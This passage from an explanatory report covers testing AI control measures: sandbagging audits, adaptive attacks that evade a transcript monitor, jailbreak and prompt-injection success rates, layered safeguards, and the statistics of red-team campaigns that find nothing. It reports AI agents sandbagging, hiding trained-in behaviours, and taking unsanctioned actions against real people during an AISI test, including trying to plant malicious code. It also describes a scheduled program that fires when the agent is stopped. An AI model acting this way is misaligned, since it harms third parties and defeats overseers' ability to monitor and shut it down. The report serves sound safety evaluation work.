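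*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a way to test whether people can detect sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. A red team of three or four people prepared a group of models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to identify those models without knowing how the red team had trained them, and a referee judged the answers. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about every sandbagging model and at most 50% suspicious of any honest one, and to give readable evidence for each accusation. The company could play the same game with its own staff before relying on them to notice when a red-team model isn't trying.

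Planted flaws give only partial protection against sandbagging, because a model that recognised them could report all 20 and leave out the real weaknesses. The company should also give the same job to people and to models from other developers. If a much weaker model finds something that the main red-team model missed, the company should look into why.

### Running the test safely

To run an adaptive test, a company gives a capable model a harmful goal and many chances to pursue it. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that when the intended route doesn't work, an agent may plan again, try another tool or turn to the real internet.

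AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which seven models made 122 runs on simulated networks, with internet access switched on and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the intended task.

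AISI was measuring ability, not testing a control measure, but an adaptive test can easily have the same elements. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes before resuming most of its work around the start of October. It tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default, and they check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. In a later analysis of the incident, AISI wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

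For the invented company, isolation would mean running the test in a copy of its systems with made-up payroll records and no internet connection. Lu recommends adding an outer boundary that the agent cannot alter and that still holds if the inner one fails. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments of this kind, which OpenAI had tested by having its own strongest models try to break out. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it resumed training. In some tests, the invented company can avoid running harmful commands altogether. For one of their methods, Griffin and colleagues had another model judge whether the revised commands would still have done the harm, instead of running them. This is safer, but the judging model can be wrong.

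Somebody also has to supervise the test while it runs. Lu suggests several supervisors, human or AI, with different expertise, because one may overlook a danger that another would see. The agent must not see their findings, because it could learn what they are looking for. But in an adaptive test, the red-team model is supposed to receive scores from the substitute monitors, so the company has to keep those monitors entirely separate from the ones that keep the test safe.

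An independent verifier checks that the safety measures work. If a network rule is supposed to block internet access, the verifier attempts a connection and checks a separately collected record of the traffic to see whether the rule blocked it. Neither the agent nor the rule's own software can change that record. The verifier should repeat the check whenever the environment changes in a way that might affect the rule.

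Shutting down the test can be difficult because an agent may have given work to other agents or scheduled it for later. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. The company needs a protected record of everything the agent has started, and it has to disable any such program before stopping the agent. Shutdown also cannot recall messages that have already left the company's network. *Securing AI testing environments*, November 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

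## How much do results change when the attacker adapts?

In most published comparisons, attackers do much better once they can adapt to the defence. The difference ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale, and much of this variation seems to depend on what the defence bases its decisions on.

### A lesson from image classifiers

The oldest evidence comes from image recognition. Around 2013, researchers found that they could alter an image so that a neural network misclassified it. Others proposed defences and tested them with the attacks available at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared to work because they made the usual automatic search for an altered image fail, but attackers who took this into account could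 still get through. The study left out certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, list similar failures in several other areas, including defences against poisoned training data. They argue that researchers forgot the lesson when they turned to language models, partly because adaptive testing had become harder. With images, an algorithm that used little computing power could beat most defences better than any person. Automatic attacks on language models are slow and use a lot of computing power, and expert humans often outperform them. Many testers therefore went back to fixed collections of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose search with little computing power and didn't adjust it to the defence.

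### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Neither involves a misaligned agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about control measures. But four of the defences are separate detectors that, like a monitor, read text and flag what looks malicious.

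For each defence, the researchers followed the original paper's test and chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to succeed. They had three kinds of automatic attack, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. This differs slightly from a miss rate, because an attempt that a detector misses can still fail if the model does not act on it.

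The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that add protective wording to the model's instructions, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against a defence that trains the model to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth.

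One of the defences depends on the attacker not knowing about a second run of the model. The automatic search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy reduced the success rate, but most attacks still got through.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human result is for all participants combined, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

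Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the scoring. They warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all. A company whose likely adversary has a small budget could reasonably expect lower figures.

### What goes into the gap

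Other comparisons have found smaller differences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models. They took the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack against each defence, then averaged each over the defences. On one model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

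However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on only 40, a subset that He and colleagues describe as vulnerable. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Testing only vulnerable cases can raise the success rate by itself. Suppose no attack ever worked on 200 of the 420 cases. A success rate of 21.7% over the full set is about 91 successes, which is 41% of the remaining 220 cases. The rate would have nearly doubled without any adaptation. The two averages don't show how much of the real gap arose this way. The invented company can avoid the problem by running its fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks.

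An evaluation should also run the attacks with the defence switched off. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports two adaptive jailbreak methods against Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The first succeeded 98% of the time with no defence and 97.9% with the classifier in place. The second succeeded 50% of the time with no defence and 39.9% with it. The classifier therefore stopped hardly any of the first kind of attack, and about a fifth of the second kind that would otherwise have worked. The defended figures alone could make the classifier look more effective against the second method than it was, because that method failed half the time even without a defence.

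Some of the attacker's gain comes from having more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's results for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. The lower real figures suggest that some cases were much harder than others, and that extra attempts helped mainly on the easier ones.

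The gap between static and adaptive attacks can also change when a developer updates its model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) calls this gap its clearest result. Yet the success rate of one single-attempt attack rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against the next minor release, within one percentage point of what a full adaptive search achieved on that release. A developer that had measured a large gap on Fable 5 and concluded that only adaptive attackers were a concern would have been wrong about the next release.

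### One monitor and thirty tasks

The studies so far mostly concern outsiders who attack a well-behaved model. Griffin and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's transcripts, which is much closer to the invented company's problem. They varied only the attack policy and kept the deployment scenario, the monitor and the 30 tasks the same. OpenAI had used the monitor in production but has since retired it. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, with instructions from OpenAI.

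Griffin and colleagues used three main kinds of attack policy: written instructions, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing the side task without a flag, and automatic editing of finished transcripts. These are the held-out monitor's miss rates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Attack policy | Main environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.2% (0.0 to 1.2) | 0.0% |
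| Instructions from an earlier study | 0.5% (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0% |
| Instructions after one round of revision | 1.3% (0.0 to 3.1) | 0.0% |
| Instructions after two rounds | 6.4% (2.6 to 11.1) | 0.2% (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Trained model, first saved version | 5.1% (1.7 to 9.6) | 0.0% |
| Trained model, last saved version | 20.8% (12.5 to 29.6) | 0.2% (0.0 to 1.0) |
| Transcripts before editing | 0.3% (0.0 to 1.7) | 0.0% |
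| Up to 50 proposed edits each | 18.7% (8.0 to 31.0) | 8.8% (3.7 to 14.1) |
| Up to 100 proposed edits each | 23.0% (10.8 to 36.8) | 14.8% (8.8 to 21.2) |
| Up to 150 proposed edits each | 22.7% (10.3 to 36.7) | 16.2% (9.4 to 23.6) |

The highest miss rate in the main environment is more than 100 times the lowest. Out of 1,000 harmful sessions, the monitor would miss two at the lowest rate and 230 at the highest.

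The intervals are wide, partly because there were only 30 tasks. They come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks, transcripts and monitor verdicts to see how much the result varies. The intervals for the last trained model and the edited transcripts overlap heavily, so the study doesn't show which attack was stronger. But the difference between 0.2% and 23.0% is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the bottom of the interval around 23.0% is 10.8%, nine times the top of the interval around 0.2%.

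A red team using only the two older sets of instructions would have reported a miss rate of 0.5% or less. Griffin and colleagues might have reported the same if they had stopped during their weeks of limited success. Trying several methods but stopping early with each would not have helped enough, because the basic instructions, the first revision and the first saved version of the trained model found a miss rate of at most 5.1% between them.

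The averages also hide large differences between side tasks. When the task was to remove the login rule, the monitor caught every successful attempt from the basic instructions, the twice-revised instructions and the last trained model, but it missed 74% of the edited transcripts, though there were only 18 of those. On two other tasks, the miss rate was 33% for the trained model and 2% or less for the edited transcripts. A company that tried only one of these methods would have concluded that its monitor was nearly perfect at catching some kinds of harm.

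An adversary able to choose the better method for each task would therefore do better than either method's average. Taking the higher of the two rates for each of the five tasks with results gives a mean of about 42%. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because it picks the higher rate after seeing the results, and a rate can be higher by chance.

The second environment covered software development instead of cloud infrastructure, and most of the attack policies had miss rates near zero there. Griffin and colleagues had developed the instructions and trained the model in the first environment, then used them unchanged in the second. By contrast, they edited the second environment's transcripts directly, and those reached a miss rate of 16.2%. The near-zero rates therefore show that these attacks did not carry over to the target monitor in a new environment, but not how well instructions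 or training developed in that environment would have done. Against one of the substitute monitors, the trained model did better in the second environment than in the first.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published results from evaluations of this kind in recent system cards, the reports that accompany their new models. Differences between two companies' miss rates may mostly reflect differences between their red teams. Even with the same red team, a miss rate applies to real misbehaviour only if the attacks resemble it in relevant ways.

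The comparisons also leave out some slow attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. None of the figures above covers an agent that adapts by spreading a harmful change over a week of ordinary jobs.

### Scores that hold up

Some measures keep their scores when the attacker adapts. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested a permission boundary and a text defence in the same system and got different kinds of result.

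The boundary is ordinary code outside the model. Every input arrives on a channel with a fixed level of trust. From most to least trusted, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents, and text from the web. Anything made from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. The code allows an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level, and it ignores any claims the text contains about itself. Because there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov could check all 8,729 possible input configurations up to a certain depth, and none of them let an untrusted input authorise an action. A short mathematical argument extends the result to inputs of any depth.

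The text defence uses a model to strip commands out of less trusted text and labels what remains with its source. Nobody can prove that this works, so Shkolnikov measured it. Against fixed attacks, the system resisted 94% of injections with the defence and 27% without it. Shkolnikov then used a second model as an adaptive attacker, with ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. Even when the attacker had a reconstructed copy of the defence, the system resisted 87%. The boundary had no violations.

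The defence succeeded in 26 of the 30 scenarios with adaptive attacks (87%, interval 70% to 95%), compared with 94% for the fixed attacks (interval 88% to 97%). The fall could be chance, or the true fall could be considerably larger. Shkolnikov also designed both the system and the test, and the attacking model was only slightly larger than the one it attacked. The result for the boundary doesn't have these weaknesses because it rests on the proof. Without the proof, the adaptive attackers' 12 attempts to trigger an action would be weak evidence.

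Narisetty and colleagues found a similar pattern without a proof. They tested Progent, a defence that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. Fixed injections succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably weak. They acknowledge this, and add that they tried only one adaptive design on one small model. In one of the three applications, the agent never followed an injection even with no defence, so a third of the average doesn't measure Progent's effect. They also work for a company that sells security tools of this type.

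He and colleagues offer an explanation for why other defences do so much worse when the attacker adapts. Those defences judge whether text looks like an attack, and the attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal. A permission boundary relies on something the attacker can't write, such as the channel on which the text arrived, so rewording doesn't change its decision.

Some defences that rely on a model rather than on code have also done fairly well against adaptive attacks. For example, He and colleagues trained a model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against this defence an average of 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to work out what caused each tool call. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 6.56%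 of the time on one model and 9.84% on another, or four and six times in 61 cases. Several rival defences did much worse than they had against fixed attacks. In both papers the researchers were testing their own defence, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues beat had also done well in their makers' tests.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for monitors, because a misaligned agent writes most of the transcript that the monitor reads, including the reasoning and the commands. The invented company can probably improve its monitoring by giving the monitor evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the engineer's original request and separately collected network records. The monitor could then check whether removing a login rule is related to tidying up server settings. But a capable agent could still choose a harmful change that looks like part of the job.

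A proof that a system enforces a permission rule doesn't show that the rule prevents harm. If a coding agent needs access to the server settings for its work, a rule that grants the access also lets the agent weaken a setting. Shkolnikov's proof covers actions but not the text of the answer, so an injection can still distort a summary that somebody relies on. Stricter rules also interfere with ordinary work. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, agents under attack completed 45.2% of their proper tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. A company that wants useful agents will therefore need both measures that rely on judgement and measures that don't.

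### Why layers cannot be scored separately

Suppose the company uses two layers, a permission rule and a monitor, and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both (10% of 10%). But if both layers miss exactly the same attempts, the second adds nothing and 10% get past.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the layers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same set of attempts, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

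*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between misses. The joint rate is 1% when *r* is 0 and 10% when *r* is 1. A moderate correlation of 0.43 makes it about 4.9%, nearly five times what the company would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

The figure of 0.43 is realistic. It is the median Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for pairs of AI judges that decide whether to allow an agent's proposed action. Yang ran four such judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. In one pair, each judge missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both judges would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

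The rule layer combined much better with the judges. On its own, it missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either of those two judges did. Together with one of them, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. A company choosing by individual scores would have added the second judge instead, and the joint miss rate would have been four times as high.

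Improving a layer's own score may not improve the combined system either. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%. When the rule layer was combined with any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing extra, because those judges already stopped every harmful action the rules newly blocked.

Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges fail independently. The tests detected no correlation between their failures, but the study was too small to rule one out. It also had no adaptive adversary. Even without one, the rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of actions that the rules had not been written for. The 1.3% is the overlap in a fixed collection of actions, and an adversary who knew both layers would look specifically for actions that get past both.

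The company has to attack the whole system at once to see what an adversary can do. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with jailbreaks against a small open model protected by up to seven safeguards. They first attacked each safeguard separately. For a stack of six, they predicted the attackers' success rate by counting the harmful requests on which the separate attacks had beaten all six, which came to 47%. When they attacked the assembled stack, they succeeded on 57% of requests, with an interval from 51% to 62%. The strongest safeguard alone had let through 65%, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

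Part of the difference may come from luck. An automatic search doesn't find the same successes every time, and if it happens to fail against one safeguard, the calculation counts that request as safe for the whole stack. Each added safeguard is another chance for this error, which makes the stack look better than it is. The error also appeared in all four two-safeguard stacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, and none of those pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

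The choice of attack can also change which layer seems to matter. At the same threshold, one filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A separate guard model provided nearly all the protection in the full stack of seven layers, and held attackers to a 3% success rate in the main test. A different automatic attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time. If the company measures each layer with whichever attack is convenient, the results may not be comparable enough to combine.

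False alarms don't combine predictably either. When the company tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one of them caused the system to refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests. With all seven running together, the system refused 83%. The additional 23% of requests were ones that no safeguard had caused it to refuse by itself. Some safeguards change the text that later ones read, so a harmless request can look suspicious by the time it reaches the last one. The company therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on the assembled system too, with the same settings it used for the attacks.

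## How much evidence is a test that finds nothing?

Suppose the invented company attacks its whole system and nothing harmful gets through. A badly flawed system can also pass a test like this. How much the company has learned depends on how much more likely a sound system is to pass than a flawed one.

### The rule of three

With fixed cases the calculation is short. Let *p* be the true miss rate, and suppose the company runs *n* harmful cases that it picked at random and independently. The system catches each one with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company looks for the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

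(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a company that finds no misses in 100 cases can put the miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for samples of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were then claiming no deaths from new keyhole operations.

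The 95% means that if the miss rate were 3% or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below 3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests that try to get harmful outputs from AI models. Zero failures in 520 trials, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests, bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure, which she calls false certification:

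| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 trials | Trials that keep this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A company that worries about a one-in-10,000 failure therefore needs a hundred times as many trials as one that worries about a one-in-100 failure.

For monitors, the number of cases may not be the main difficulty. A miss rate of 1% would be very good, and catching all of 299 attacks, a feasible number to run, is enough to put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But that bound covers only the kind of attack in the test set. In Griffin and colleagues' study, the miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the attack policy. If the monitor had caught all of 299 attacks from the weakest policy, the bound would have been correct for those attacks but would not have shown how often the monitor missed attacks from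 the strongest.

### Cases that resemble one another

The company's 100 attacks might really be ten scenarios with ten variants each. If the monitor catches one attempt to remove the login rule, it will probably catch the other nine, so the variants add less than ten unrelated attacks would. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent cases that would be as informative. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

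*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems built from templates. When each set of 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

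The correlation in Qiu's pilot data was 0.74. If the company's attacks were as closely related, its 100 cases would be equivalent to 100/(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, independent cases. A test with no misses would then bound the miss rate at roughly 21% instead of 3%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation itself for the final figure.

Other material can be much less correlated. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation within a project of about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much evidence as 26 chosen at random. The company therefore has to measure the correlation for its own attacks. It can't do this from a test with only two or three scenarios, because it would have almost nothing to compare. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results, which the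 company could take from previous rounds of testing.

Running the same case many times adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models judge the same answers ten times each. The ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the instructions. If repeated judgements have a correlation of *ρ*, no number of them can give more information than 1/*ρ* independent judgements. If the company runs 100 transcripts past its monitor ten times each, it learns how consistent the monitor is, but it doesn't have 1,000 independent trials.

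Repeats can also confuse readers about what the company counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a harmful response. That gives a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

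### From a bound to the odds

The company needs Bayes' rule to work out the probability that its system is unsafe, because a bound on the miss rate doesn't give that probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the company thinks before the test that a flawed system and an acceptable one are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. After the test, it multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is flawed divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable.

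Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that a testing procedure reports a failure when the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ for the chance that it reports one when the system is acceptable. One trial then comes back clean with probability 1 − *q*₁ in the first case and 1 − *q*₀ in the second. For *n* independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring the result is.

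For a fixed test, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are two failure rates. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one because developers often claim to have halved a model's failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure give a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%.

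A single failure doesn't always count against the system in this comparison. In 520 trials, the company would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one makes the lower rate more likely. At both 0.1% and 0.05% it would expect fewer than one, so seeing one makes the higher rate more likely. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure also proves that the system can fail in that way. The company should fix a confirmed flaw whichever rate the failure makes more likely.

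Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a given testing budget. Suppose the company can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the unsafe failure rate is below about one in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Rescoring the same results can't raise the ceiling. The company would need a test that better separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones, or a different kind of evidence.

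### One clean campaign

The same formula works for an adaptive test, where each trial is a whole red-team campaign. Kaur writes about harmful model outputs, so applying the formula to control measures extends it beyond its original use. Here, "unsafe" means that the measures have a serious gap, which the company might define as a weakness that lets an agent get at least 10% of its harmful sessions past the monitor. A campaign "reports a failure" if the red team claims to have found such a gap.

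Suppose a campaign finds a serious gap 70% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there isn't. It is run at 200 companies, half of which have a serious gap. Of the 100 with a gap, 30 get a clean result, as do 95 of the 100 without one. So 30 of the 125 companies with a clean result, or 24%, have a serious gap. The formula gives the same answer, since the prior odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

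If all 125 companies then run a second, independent campaign, it finds nothing at 9 of the 30 with a serious gap and at about 90 of the 95 without one. For a company whose second campaign finds nothing, the chance of a serious gap falls to about 9%.

The chance of a gap after testing depends heavily on the estimate before it. A company that starts by putting the chance at 20% would lower it to about 7% after one campaign that finds nothing, while a company that starts at 80% would still be at 56%.

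Even if the red team made hundreds of attempts, they don't count as hundreds of trials, because each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. If the team starts with a bad idea, the next fifty attempts may be variations on it. As Kaur puts it, an expert who makes a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, has run one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) likewise does not count correlated actions within one episode as additional trials. If the company entered 100 attempts into the formula as 100 trials, it would get odds of about one in 10⁵⁰ that the system has a serious gap, which is absurd. To run a second trial, the team would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

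Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzing, which means sending a program a huge number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer is used to help certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme had no rule for how long the fuzzer must run, so individual researchers decided from experience.

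Böhme suggests borrowing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. The chance that the next input reveals a new kind of behaviour is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. If 10,000 inputs have produced 50 kinds of behaviour that each occurred only once, that chance is about 0.5%. If none of the inputs has caused a failure, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will.

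However, the estimate assumes that the fuzzer doesn't learn from its results. A fuzzer that learns should become more likely to find a failure as it goes on, and Böhme leaves the necessary correction to future research. Even a corrected estimate would cover only failures that this fuzzer can produce and recognise. A red team that never thinks of spreading an attack over several sessions has the same limitation.

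### Why the attack success rate is not enough

A red team might advertise that it beats 90% of the systems it attacks. To interpret a clean campaign, a company also needs to know how often the team reports a failure in an acceptable system. If that rate is also 90%, the likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is 0.10/0.10, or 1, so the result gives the company no evidence about whether its system is acceptable.

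In one of Kaur's illustrations, two procedures have the same attack success rate on unsafe systems, reporting failures in 90% of them. The first also reports failures in 10% of acceptable systems, and the second in 85%. If the chance of a serious gap starts at 50%, one clean campaign lowers it to 10% with the first procedure but only to 40% with the second. Five clean campaigns with the second procedure provide slightly less evidence than one with the first.

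According to Kaur, one clean campaign that separates the two kinds of system well provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test, when the prompts have to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The campaign's rates are invented, so this comparison shows what a good campaign could achieve, not what any red team has achieved.

A red team could easily report failures in 85% of acceptable systems if the company set the threshold for failure too low. If one missed transcript counts as a failure, a persistent team will probably find one that the monitor misses, whatever the monitor. The company can set a higher threshold, such as a miss rate of at least 10% on tasks that the red team didn't use in development, and confirm each finding before counting it.

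In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of studies that rank systems by attack success rate. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, while others allow only one attempt. The researchers liken comparing these two kinds of rate to comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two figures measure different things. The company should therefore compare two red teams' results only if the teams had the same goals, access, number of attempts and definition of success.

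### How well the company knows the two rates

The 70% in the worked example is the red team's find rate on the 20 planted flaws, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The 24% chance of a serious gap after one clean campaign is therefore a rough estimate. It would be 36% if the true find rate were 46%, and 11% if it were 88%.

Real rates may also be lower than 70%. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Finding a hidden behaviour is a different task from beating a monitor, but if a red team's rate were 35.5%, one clean campaign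 would lower the company's estimate only from 50% to about 40%.

The rate of wrong reports, *q*₀, is harder to measure because the company needs a system that it already knows to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when a good estimate isn't available, since a higher *q*₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence. The effect is small in this example. If the red team wrongly reported a gap 20% of the time instead of 5%, one clean campaign would leave a 27% chance of a serious gap instead of 24%. The higher rate would matter much more if the team reported a gap, because the likelihood ratio would be 3.5 instead of 14. The company can check each reported gap, but it can't check a clean result this way, so it should spend more of its effort on measuring *q*₁.

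### Two campaigns with the same blind spots

The fall from 24% to 9% depended on the second campaign being independent of the first. Suppose instead that the red-team model reliably finds 70% of the possible kinds of gap and never finds the other 30%. Repeating the campaign then gives the same result every time, and the chance of a serious gap stays at about 24%.

A second run that finds nothing often adds some evidence, but less than the test's overall miss rate would imply. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator with chat access found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. Two runs would both miss the first behaviour less than 1% of the time and the second 54% of the time, which averages to 27%. A company that used only the overall miss rate of about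 40% would square it and get 16%. That would be too optimistic even if chance alone decided which runs succeeded on each behaviour.

Using models from different developers may help less than the company hopes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their mistakes were so correlated that the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models were classifying sentences, so the result may not carry over to red teams, but it is a reason to measure the overlap between them instead of assuming there is none.

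When the overlap is unknown, the company can bound it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence. If each of two campaigns misses 30% of gaps, the share that both miss is between 0% and 30%. A cautious company would assume 30%, which treats the second campaign as adding nothing, until it had evidence that the two teams miss different gaps.

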